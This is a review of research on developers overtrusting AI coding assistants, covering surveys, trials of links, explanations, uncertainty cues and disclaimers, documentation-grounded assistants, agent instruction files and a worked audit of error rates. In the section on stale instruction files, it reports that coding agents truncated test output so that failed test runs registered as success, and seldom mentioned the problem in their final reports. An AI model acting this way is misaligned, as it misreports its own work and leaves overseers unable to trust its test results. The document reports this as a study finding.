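The argument that developers overtrust AI answers is stronger when they use the same assistant to learn a library and to write the code. Suppose a developer new to the AWS library asks how to limit the connection time, and the assistant wrongly tells her that the setting is called `connectTimeout`, then writes code with that name. She reviews every line carefully, as she said in the survey she would, but misses the mistake because she is checking the code against what the assistant taught her.

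In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 78.1% of respondents validated AI-generated code by reading it, 46.0% ran automated tests, and 45.3% cross-checked documentation. In the interviews, one person who had used AI to build a project in an unfamiliar technology could verify how it behaved but not its code. Nine interviewees cross-checked with another AI tool, while six consulted documentation or did other research. A second model can catch some errors but may share others, as Churilov found with invented package names.

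Relying on one's own knowledge has a similar weakness. The junior developer who said he trusted nothing he couldn't validate had also practically stopped reading documentation. If he knows a library well, he can often spot a wrong answer from memory, but not when the answer concerns a setting that changed after he learned it. The participants also listed external libraries "not worth studying" among the things they gave to AI, and they would be least able to judge the details of those libraries.

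Senior developers are less likely than junior developers to ask an AI model first, even though doing so is probably safer for them because they should be better at spotting its mistakes. They may be more sceptical, or they may know where to find the right page, which makes documentation quicker for them than for a beginner.

Asking the assistant first seems mostly a reasonable way to save time. Overtrust is more likely at the next step, when a developer accepts a fact because the code looks right or runs. None of these studies measured how often that happened. They also didn't collect ratings of trust in AI answers and search results on the same scale, so they can't show whether developers overtrust AI more than search.

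### Who took part and who paid

Recruitment probably biased the results in both directions. Stack Overflow found respondents to the 2025 survey mainly through its own channels (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). Developers who have replaced the site with a chatbot are less likely to see an invitation, so the survey may understate how many ask AI first. Responses also fell from more than 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026, and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the trust question. Our World in Data, which republishes some of the results, warns that the respondents aren't a random sample and that the question about AI use changed in 2026.

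The smaller studies skew in the opposite direction because nearly everyone in them already used AI at work. Vella and Blincoe excluded people who didn't use AI at work, and 41% of their first group lived in New Zealand. De Souza Santos and colleagues recruited mainly through Prolific, a paid research platform, and say that their results don't estimate how common any behaviour is. Bastos and Ribeiro found participants through a personal network and LinkedIn.

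Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the survey results. It sells AI companies access to its archive of human-written answers, and a finding that 93% of developers want sources helps advertise that business. When the 2025 results came out, the company wrote that they validated its vision of providing "trusted, human-verified knowledge". It has also promoted community knowledge to managers by citing the finding that 75% of developers would ask another person when they don't trust AI. OpenAI, which helped design the February survey, sells AI assistants and benefits from evidence that developers use them to learn. These interests are a reason to rely on the exact questions and answers instead of the headlines, but they don't make the figures wrong.

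Developers may also describe their own habits too favourably. Nearly all of the junior developers in Brazil said that AI creates dependence in general, and nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves. Checking code is a professional duty, so developers may overstate how often they do it. Jahan and colleagues interviewed one developer who had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of review, still hadn't looked at every file. In their survey, 3.6% said they rarely or never verified AI-generated code, but 10.2% chose "rarely validate" in answer to a later question about how they validated it before production use.

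## Trials of ways to reduce overtrust

Checking more answers helps developers only if they check the ones that are wrong. Researchers have tried to get people to do this by changing the AI's answer, the interface around it, or what users know about AI. A remedy works if people accept fewer wrong answers without a similar rise in the number of right answers they reject.

In most of these trials, as in several earlier experiments, half of the AI's answers were wrong.

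### Explanations and links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant got half of them wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
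| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Links | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 20.1% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone led people to accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer right ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the improvement on wrong answers.

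Explanations may still be worth including. Compared with links alone, links with explanations led people to accept 8.7 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 6.5 more of every 100 right ones. If those rates stayed the same, adding explanations would leave people with more right answers whenever the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time, though they would also accept more of its errors.

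When answers had no explanation, adding links raised the time people spent on a wrong answer from 53 to 83 seconds, and on a right one from 63 to 74. People still seemed to like the links, rating the justification for right answers 4.45 out of 7 with them and 2.58 without.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. This comparison includes only three questions with contradictory explanations. No right answer came with a contradiction, so the trial can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers. Software that highlighted contradictions might help, but it would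 miss a wrong answer that used `connectTimeout` consistently.

In their experiment with exam problems, Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation: an argument for the AI's answer, arguments for and against it, the model's full written reasoning, and a summary of that reasoning.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Explanations rated helpful |
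| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 54.2% | 39.6% | – |
| Argument for | 58.0% | 26.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% | 72.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 51.0% | 34.0% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 54.0% | 25.0% | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't quite support "only". The summary also reduced both mistakes, and people who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a drop of 7 points. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

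### How a citation helps or harms

Suppose an assistant wrongly recommends `connectTimeout` for version 3 and links to the AWS page. The link corrects the mistake if the developer:

1. opens the page,
2. finds the line about this setting,
3. notices that the name is different, and
4. believes the page over the answer.

The link does harm if she never opens it but takes its presence as a sign that the answer is well supported.

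In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. When it was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. They may have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

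Of those who opened a link under a wrong answer, 63% still got the question wrong. Finding the relevant passage and noticing that it conflicts with the answer can be difficult. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each saw one AI recommendation that contradicted its source and one that broke a requirement in the instructions. Six spotted the broken requirement, but only one spotted the contradiction.

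Some evidence suggests that links to sources can also give false reassurance. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study wrote that answers with sources "were more credible". When the assistant was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. A participant in an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

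However, unopened links don't seem to have made people's answers worse. When the assistant was wrong, people who didn't open the links were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people who had no links. The links in this experiment were real and relevant. Irrelevant links could reassure people just as much without helping those who opened them.

People seem less likely to open links when an answer looks complete. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people medical questions and gave them AI answers with links and a search box. With plain answers, people opened links 56% of the time. When a diagram broke the answer into reasoning steps and showed how uncertain each one was, they opened links 32% of the time and also searched the web less. One participant explained that the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

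Being observed may make people open sources more often. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people worked while explaining their thoughts aloud to a researcher, and they opened sources more often (63.8%) than participants in the online experiment (25.8%). The tasks also differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap. Kim and colleagues suggest placing links above the explanation, but they didn't test this.

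A direct link to the relevant line should help most with the second and third steps. This is an inference from the maze experiment, where explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check.

### Stated uncertainty

The best evidence for having an assistant express doubt in words is now mainly of historical interest. *I'm Not Sure, But…* reports an experiment from September 2023 in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants saw answers from a Microsoft chatbot, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the chatbot's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

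These phrases lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 67.0% to 52.2% without increasing rejection of right ones, which went from 11.5% to 9.8%. This result meets the test for better calibration. Impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but" had a weaker effect. People didn't take longer overall, but their willingness to use the assistant fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

The researchers added the phrases at random, so the wording didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People probably did better because the phrases prompted them to check. They reported searching the web for 34.1% of the answers with a first-person expression of doubt and 23.0% of the other answers. Still, when the chatbot was wrong, people who saw these phrases were right 47.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without any AI.

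Phrases expressing certainty or doubt could help more if they matched the real chance of error, as the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests. Inaccurate ones could do considerable damage. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on those that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time.

### Highlighted words and code

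An interface can also show a model's uncertainty visually. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a bar for the whole answer, a diagram of reasoning steps, and red shading on individual words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 52% | 17% |
| Whole answer | 55% | 23% |
| Each reasoning step | 52% | 18% |
| Each word | 57% | 11% |

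None of the displays improved accuracy or changed how long people took. Shading single words made people agree with the AI more often overall, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers. Spatharioti and colleagues had more success with coloured numbers, but in their experiment people could usually find the error by asking a simple follow-up question.

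One reason for these poor results is that a model can give a wrong answer a high probability. Another is that a low probability doesn't always mean a mistake, as an early experiment with programmers showed. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 employees of a technology company three short Python tasks, each with faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model. For one task, the researchers marked the fragments to which Codex had given a low probability. For another, they marked the fragments that other programmers had changed when repairing the same code. The participants could run the code and a set of tests.

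| Fragments marked | Average time, out of 10 minutes | Tests passed | Marked fragments changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.28 | 38.3% | – |
| Low probability | 9.58 | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Likely to need changes | 8.61 | 50.0% | 64.7% |

The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Programmers were clearly faster when the marks showed code likely to be changed than when they showed code the model had given a low probability, and they also found the marks on likely changes more useful. When a model names a new variable, many names would work, so each gets a low probability even though none is wrong. Marks on likely changes avoid this problem, but the researchers could make them only because other people had already fixed the same code, so a real tool would probably do worse.

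### Disclaimers and training

Many chatbots permanently display a reminder that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a reminder with two other ways to reduce overtrust. About 400 people answered two questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One version of the advice included a disclaimer telling them to verify the information, a second highlighted uncertain words, and a third argued for an answer without stating it.

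The results for the law school questions cover only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting failed the calibration test because it made people reject right advice more, almost as much as it made them resist wrong advice. Leaving out the final answer did slightly better on these questions, but in the estimation task it made people much less likely to move towards helpful advice (67% did, compared with 91% with plain advice).

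The one-sentence disclaimer was the only remedy that reduced both mistakes, and it took hardly any extra time. But the evidence for it is weak. It produced the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons of overall calibration, and that improvement didn't appear in the estimation task. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

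People found the advice less helpful with all three remedies, and those who saw highlighted words also thought it less accurate. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behaviour.

More detailed warnings resemble training. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either an ordinary disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards dealt with health, and some explained why the models make mistakes. Those shown the cards had to rate the importance of each one and write a short reflection.

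The cards lowered trust in AI health information by just under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The drop was larger among people who knew less about AI, who had tended to trust it more. But the cards didn't make people more confident overall about deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who like analytical thinking less.

The researchers didn't measure whether people accepted right or wrong answers, so this trial can't show whether calibration improved. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which tutorials on machine learning reduced overreliance, though the effect varied between tasks and users. None of these studies tested a course for developers, and the older review of automation bias concluded that training cannot prevent it.

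### Thinking before seeing the answer

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is a form of *cognitive forcing*. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes cognitive forcing as interrupting people as they decide, so that they think analytically instead of using a rule of thumb. Zheng and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that measures that encourage deliberation can reduce overreliance, but users tend to like them less.

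Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself to prevent overtrust. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, but with plain advice they still switched to wrong answers in 56% of the relevant cases. They also rejected a third of the right advice. No group saw the advice straight away, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped.

How much a first guess helps a developer probably depends on what she already knows. If she correctly guesses `connectionTimeout` and the assistant gives the old name from version 2, the disagreement may send her to the documentation. If she remembers the old name, the assistant's wrong answer will seem to confirm it. If she has never used the library, guessing mostly wastes time.

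Asking users about their preferences before answering can lead them to accept more faulty recommendations. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. This group accepted 52% of faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and 76% of sound ones, compared with 61%. They were also more satisfied and spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation instead of 81, but they did not rate their trust in the assistant any higher.

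People were also more likely to accept a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than one on another topic (43%). A coding tool might ask a developer whether to set one timeout for the whole program or one for each request. If the code then follows her choice but uses a setting from the wrong version, she may be less likely to notice the mistake.

### Which results should hold for developers

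Of these trials, only the one by Vasconcelos and colleagues let people run code, and running it didn't expose every error. In one task, deleting a marked `0` made the code pass all the supplied tests but left it wrong for one unusual input. Three of nine programmers who saw marks on code likely to be changed made this mistake, as did three of ten who saw marks on low-probability code and two of eleven who saw no marks. Remedies that point to errors a test would reveal may therefore save developers time without doing much to calibrate their trust. Developers need more help with errors that tests may miss, such as an ignored setting or an insecure default.

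Links should help with programming questions, perhaps more than they helped with trivia, because a page of official documentation often has one line that answers the question. Explanations probably make people more likely to accept wrong answers about programming too. Programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues said ChatGPT's logical explanations were one reason they missed its errors.

Having a model state its uncertainty is less likely to help when its answer uses an outdated interface. A model trained on thousands of old programs that use `connectTimeout` may give that name without a warning, even if the interface has since changed. A permanent disclaimer is also unlikely to keep working on a developer who sees it dozens of times a day.

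Developers already adjust their trust to some extent. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), some participants trusted the model more on tasks they considered manageable, and trust also depended on whether they thought the model had the right context. This is sensible, but it would not protect them when the model gives a wrong setting name, because looking up a name seems like an easy task.

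### Which results should hold for coding agents

None of these trials tested a coding agent. An agent may choose a timeout setting without fetching the AWS page, and the developer may see only the finished code and a short report. She may then never see the links or expressions of doubt that could prompt her to check a fact, so these remedies will probably do little unless the agent attaches them to the relevant lines of code.

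The effects that increase acceptance seem more likely to carry over to agents. An agent's report that it has finished and tested the work resembles a one-sided explanation, and an agent that asks questions before it starts may make developers review its code less carefully.

Marking doubtful lines could help a developer decide where to look in 200 lines of new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a tool could learn which lines to mark from records of programmers' edits. But programmers mostly fix the errors they notice, so these records would contain few corrections of errors that are easy to miss, such as a timeout setting that the library silently ignores.

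## How organisations can keep documentation the primary reference

Publishers such as AWS want people to use their software correctly, and companies that build on that software want their developers and coding agents to get its details right. Both can take steps to protect the role of official documentation, but they have to decide beforehand whether developers should open it first or use it to settle disagreements.

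### Opened first or used to settle disagreements

The best argument for opening documentation first is that developers learn from it. Someone who reads a page about client settings also sees settings she didn't know to ask about. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with only written instructions and web search did better on a quiz than those who also had an AI assistant. Developers may later need this knowledge to notice a wrong AI answer.

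When people stop visiting their pages, publishers lose information about their users and can also lose income, as Tailwind Labs did. Nam and colleagues analysed a month of page views by more than 100,000 users of four Google services. The pages people visited were related to their experience and to whether they later used the service's API. Some visitors seemed to be deciding whether to adopt a product, while others looked only at prices. A publisher can't see these patterns if an assistant fetches a single page for each question.

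The main argument against reading documentation first is that developers get less done. In the Android experiment by Acar and colleagues, people limited to the documentation finished fewer tasks than those with Stack Overflow, though their code was more often secure. A rule against asking AI first would also be hard to enforce, since some of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI even after explicit warnings not to. And when a coding agent picks a timeout setting, the developer may never ask a question, so she doesn't choose which source to consult first.

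For most companies that use other people's software, it makes more sense to treat documentation as the authority than to expect developers to read it first. Reading it first is still worth the time when a developer is starting on a library she will use for months or whose code she will have to review. The choice matters more to companies that publish documentation. A cloud provider that charges for use can benefit from correct code even if nobody opens its documentation, but a company that advertises in its documentation needs another way to reach customers if developers don't read it.

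Documentation can't settle every disagreement, because it is the best evidence of what the maker promises but not of what the installed software does. If the documentation and the software conflict, at least one of them needs fixing. An undocumented function may work today and disappear in the next release.

### Assistants that answer from the documentation

Either kind of organisation can build an assistant that answers only from current documentation. Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026), in *Before the Ticket*, describe a support assistant for Purdue University's research computers that includes a tool of this kind. The tool works as follows:

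1. A program collects 849 documentation pages and cuts them into 5,388 passages, keeping section headings and code blocks intact.
2. For each question, one search looks for passages with a similar meaning and another looks for the same words, so that an exact command name isn't missed.
3. A second model ranks the results, and the best six passages go to a language model.
4. The language model has instructions to answer only from those passages, cite their pages, and say when they are not enough.
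5. If no passage is relevant enough, the tool replies that the documentation doesn't cover the question, without calling the language model. It did so for 19 of 400 test questions.

The last step is important because models sometimes invent answers even when they have the documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 models about details that the supplied documents didn't contain. With about 32,000 tokens (short fragments of text) of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other strong models did so 5% to 7% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented answers more than 10% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but giving a model a few relevant passages is probably still safer than giving it a whole manual.

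Retrieving documentation helps models with specialised libraries. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* reports that retrieval improved models' use of less common libraries by 83% to 220%. In *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* (2025), reviewers scored GPT-4o's answers to 37 questions about PETSc, a library for scientific computing, without knowing how each was produced. Retrieving documentation improved 20 answers and worsened 3. When a second model also ranked the retrieved passages, 25 answers improved and none got worse. The researchers had earlier asked ChatGPT about `KSPBurb`, a name they had made up, and it described a method for solving equations. With retrieval, the answer was that no such function exists.

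An assistant can also check its quotations before it answers. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Bloomberg in which a model first copies relevant passages from the retrieved documents. Ordinary software then compares each passage with its source, five words at a time. It keeps passages that match well, trims those that match partly, looks for the right source if a passage has the wrong link, and discards passages that match nothing. In a second call, the model writes the answer from the remaining passages, and each citation opens the source at the highlighted text.

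| Results on about 500 questions from employees | Asked to cite sources | With quotations checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model: cited a suitable source | 52% | 77% |
| Smaller model: gave a link it had not retrieved | 31% | 0% |
| Larger model: cited a suitable source | 73% | 93% |
| Larger model: gave a link it had not retrieved | 18% | 0% |

The check added about two seconds to each answer. It makes invented links nearly impossible, but a real quotation can still come from an outdated page or answer a different question. The figures measure whether the citations were suitable, not whether the answers were correct.

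Giving documentation priority can also make answers worse. Purdue's assistant combines the documentation tool with a model trained on old support requests, and follows the documentation when the two disagree about a fact such as a command or a link. On a 5-point correctness scale, the combined answers scored 2.66, while the trained model scored 3.20 on its own and the same model without that training scored 2.87. The combined answers followed the documentation tool 78% of the time, although the documentation often doesn't cover the specific error a user sees.

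These scores measure agreement with what support staff had told users, which favours a model trained on similar replies. They are still a good reason to give documentation priority only on facts it states. Barezi and colleagues' unfavourable result is particularly credible because they were evaluating their own system, as were the teams at PETSc and Bloomberg.

### Pages that software can find and read

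Publishers can make their documentation easier for assistants to use, even assistants they don't control. They can put the version in every section heading as well as at the top of the page. Retrieval systems cut pages into passages, so a model might otherwise receive the line about `connectTimeout` without the label "version 2". A stable link to each setting also lets a person check an answer without searching a long page. If the link changes with every release, links in old answers and code comments will break.

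Since version 16.2, Next.js, a framework for building web applications, has included its documentation in the package that developers install. An agent can read the pages for that exact version without going online, and upgrading the framework also updates the pages. This avoids the outdated stored copies that Chen and colleagues found.

Plain-text pages also help because most of the agents that Borysenko tested would miss text that a page's scripts add. Next.js offers each page in Markdown, a simple text format, at the same address with `.md` added. The Markdown version leaves out menus and page layout, so a model has less text to process. No test seems to have measured how much Markdown improves answers, but it helps when the relevant text would otherwise be missing.

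The case for llms.txt is weaker. This file links to a site's documentation pages, and some publishers also offer a single file with the full text. No tool in Borysenko's test requested llms.txt. *From Overload to Insights* (2026) recommends the format for scientific software but notes that it helps only if publishers maintain it and tools read it. Next.js documentation pages link to the site's llms.txt, so an agent that fetches one page can find the others. The file is easy to generate automatically, but publishers shouldn't expect much from it alone.

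An organisation can give agents more direct access to its documentation through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI tools to outside services. The server lists what it offers, such as a search of the version 3 documentation, and the information each request needs. The agent sends a question and receives passages from the documentation. *Harness Engineering* (2026) found that 8 of the 11 agents it studied supported MCP. The documentation for Pi, one of the other three, rejects the protocol and recommends writing command-line tools with instructions instead.

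MCP connects an agent to documentation, but the agent may not use the connection, and the server may not find the right passage. Purdue's assistant avoids the first problem by consulting its documentation tool for every technical question.

The content of the pages matters too. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), official documentation helped agents work with one business platform, ERPNext, but hindered them on another, ServiceNow. ERPNext's pages each describe one kind of record, its fields and how to create it. With ServiceNow's pages, agents spent much of their effort on retrieval and chose needlessly complicated solutions.

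Giving an AI assistant more material can worsen its results. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tested models on private libraries. Adding source code to the correct reference entries worsened 12 of 16 measures, whereas usage examples improved all 16 compared with no retrieval. A company documenting its own library should therefore probably write examples before it gives an assistant access to all the code.

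### Instruction files for coding agents

Many coding agents read an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. About a quarter of popular, active projects on GitHub have one, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). A company can use the file to tell agents which documentation to consult. For the timeout example, it might contain:

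*Before changing AWS client settings, check the installed version and read the matching "Client constructors" page. Use only names listed there.*

Instruction files reach agents more reliably than reference pages stored in the same project. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of the agents' interactions with documentation, and API references for only 1.3%. Gao and Chen counted only files within the project, not web pages, so agents may have consulted more reference documentation than these figures show.

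In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reports testing an agent on functions too new to be in the models' training data. Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tests. Vercel then supplied the documentation as a "skill", a package that an agent can open when it decides it needs help. The agent did not open it in 56% of cases, and the pass rate stayed at 53%. Explicitly telling the agent to use the package raised the rate to 79%, and putting a short index of the documentation directly in AGENTS.md raised it to 100%.

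Two independent tests found little or no benefit from instruction files on ordinary programming tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents. Files written by a project's developers raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. AI-written files slightly lowered the share of solved tasks on average and increased costs by 20% or more. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on correctness.

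| Test | Run by | Tests passed without the file | With the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Next.js functions | Vercel | 53% | 100% |
| Next.js tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | Vercel | 71% | 100% |
| Next.js tasks, Kimi K2.5 | Vercel | 19% | 52% |
| Changes to three Python projects, Claude Code | Khatri | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Changes to three Python projects, Codex | Khatri | 58.8% | 56.9% |

The second and third rows come from Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, which lists improvements for all 12 combinations of model and agent. Each combination took only 21 tests, so one that passed them all could still have a failure rate of up to about 13%. According to a footnote, the last column shows "additional" tests passed with documentation. If Vercel didn't subtract the tests that an agent passed only without documentation, the column overstates the benefit.

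The vendor and independent results don't necessarily conflict. Vercel chose tasks that required facts the models lacked, and its file told agents where to find them. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had usually failed at the programming itself, and an instruction file could not have supplied what they were missing. Khatri's experiment was also small and would have failed to detect even a 30-point improvement almost half the time.

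Instruction files are therefore most useful for facts that a model is likely to get wrong. Agents tend to follow these files. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, a warning that the full tests took over 20 minutes seemed to make Claude Code run them less often. General descriptions of a project's folders, by contrast, didn't help agents find the right files faster.

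Because agents follow instruction files, an outdated line can do harm. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 22 bugs from three real projects, each with an outdated line in its instructions. The study compared the outdated line with a corrected one and with no line at all, in 732 runs.

In one project, the file gave the old location of a test folder, and agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. The test command failed, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the system report success. As a result, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs. The agents recovered and fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, so someone who looked only at the results would have missed the problem. In another project, no task needed the outdated line, and agents never used it.

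Correcting the line stopped agents from using the old locations, but deleting it left some agents guessing them. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. A link to version 2 of the AWS documentation could likewise remain in place long after the move to version 3, and it could do more harm if the old setting name caused no error.

### Review rules, page owners and corrections

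A company can require a documentation link for code changes in which a mistake would be serious and hard to notice, such as changes to security settings, deprecated functions, usage limits and licences. The developer should cite the exact line and the installed version, and the reviewer should open the link. The developer should also quote the line so that the reviewer can compare it with the code more easily, because people can open a source and still miss the error, as they often did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

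No published trial seems to have tested such a rule with professional developers. Agents may need the rule too, since Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation. Agents were also less likely to run tests soon after reading documentation than at other times.

One option is to give agents a checklist. *When LLMs Lag Behind* asked models to check that their code didn't contain the deprecated function and that the replacement had all its required arguments and no invented ones. This self-check helped more than reasoning in advance. A model can still approve its own mistake, so a person should check the line of code when a mistake would be serious.

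A publisher that uses AI to answer support questions can make a named person responsible for each reply. PETSc's system shows a draft to the library's developers, who can send, revise or discard it. Each reply sent carries the name of the developer who approved it. When PETSc described the system in 2025, it was still in private testing and had not sent any AI-written replies to the public mailing list.

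Pages need named owners for a similar reason. The three outdated lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had remained through 2, 4 and 13 later edits of their files, so regular editing doesn't guarantee that someone checks every line. Mehtiyev and colleagues also cite Treude and Baltes, who found possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects.

An owner can automate part of the work. Mehtiyev and colleagues found their cases with a script that extracted every file location from the instructions and checked whether each one still existed. A company could run a similar script whenever its code changes. But *Context-as-AI-Service* (2026) points out that a page can look correct by itself while depending on code, examples or tests elsewhere. The owner therefore needs to hear about changes to those as well as to the page.

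Wrong answers can help owners find faulty pages, but only if someone reports them. In the experiment with outdated instructions, agents used an old location in 133 runs but mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21 of them. Next.js now has an experimental feature that tells agents to note missing, unclear or conflicting documentation while they work. The agent removes private details and opens a report, which the developer must review and send. Borysenko describes MCP servers that accept feedback in a similar way.

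A useful report contains the question, the answer, the software version and the evidence that the answer was wrong. The owner can then find out what happened:

- If the page is wrong or unclear, the owner corrects it.
- If the page is right but the assistant didn't retrieve it, the team improves the search or the page's headings.
- If the assistant retrieved the right passage but contradicted it, the team changes the assistant's instructions or its model.

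The team should then allow time for stored copies to expire, ask the question again, and keep it as a test for future versions. Soundslice discovered only by accident that ChatGPT was recommending a feature its product didn't have, so a publisher can also ask popular assistants common questions from time to time.

### An audit of 200 questions

Published error rates may not apply to a particular company's libraries and questions, so it makes sense for the company to measure its own assistant's error rate. In a hypothetical audit, a team takes a random sample of 200 questions that developers have asked the assistant, removes private information, and records the software version each question concerns. The team then asks the assistant all 200 questions again and compares its answers with the official documentation for those versions.

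People should do the final scoring of AI answers, because *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) found that automated judges often marked correct new code as unsupported. Scoring 200 answers at five minutes each takes about 17 hours.

Suppose 12 answers are wrong, an error rate of 6%. The true rate for all such questions could be higher or lower, and the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

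Here the error rate *p* is 0.06, the number of questions *n* is 200, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives a range of about 3.5% to 10%. Kabra and colleagues use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which would give 2.7% to 9.3%. It works poorly when errors are rare, and with no errors its interval would have zero width. Even with the better formula, an audit of 200 questions is too small to detect small improvements reliably. If a second audit with new questions found only 6 errors, compared with 12 in the first, the difference could still be due to chance.

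The average also hides where the errors are. Suppose 150 questions concern stable functions and 50 concern settings that changed in the past year:

| Type of question | Wrong answers | Error rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable functions | 3 of 150 | 2% | 0.7% to 5.7% |
| Recently changed settings | 9 of 50 | 18% | 10% to 31% |

Next, the team tests whether developers can spot the errors. Five developers judge each of the 12 wrong answers and 48 right ones. With 15 developers, each person sees 20 answers, 4 of them wrong. They can run code and open documentation as usual, and they decide whether they would use each answer.

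Suppose developers accept 39 of the 60 wrong answers they see and 216 of the 240 right ones. Their overreliance rate is 65% and their underreliance rate is 10%. At these rates, if 60 of 1,000 ordinary answers were wrong, developers would accept 39 of those and reject 94 of the 940 right ones. These estimates are rough, because all 60 judgments of wrong answers concern the same 12 errors, and people may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

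The team can now set checking rules. With a 3-minute check that always finds the error, the break-even cost of an error is 3 minutes divided by the error rate. To be cautious, the team can use the top of each interval:

| Type of question | Check when an error would cost more than, at the measured rate | At the top of the interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable functions | 150 minutes | 53 minutes |
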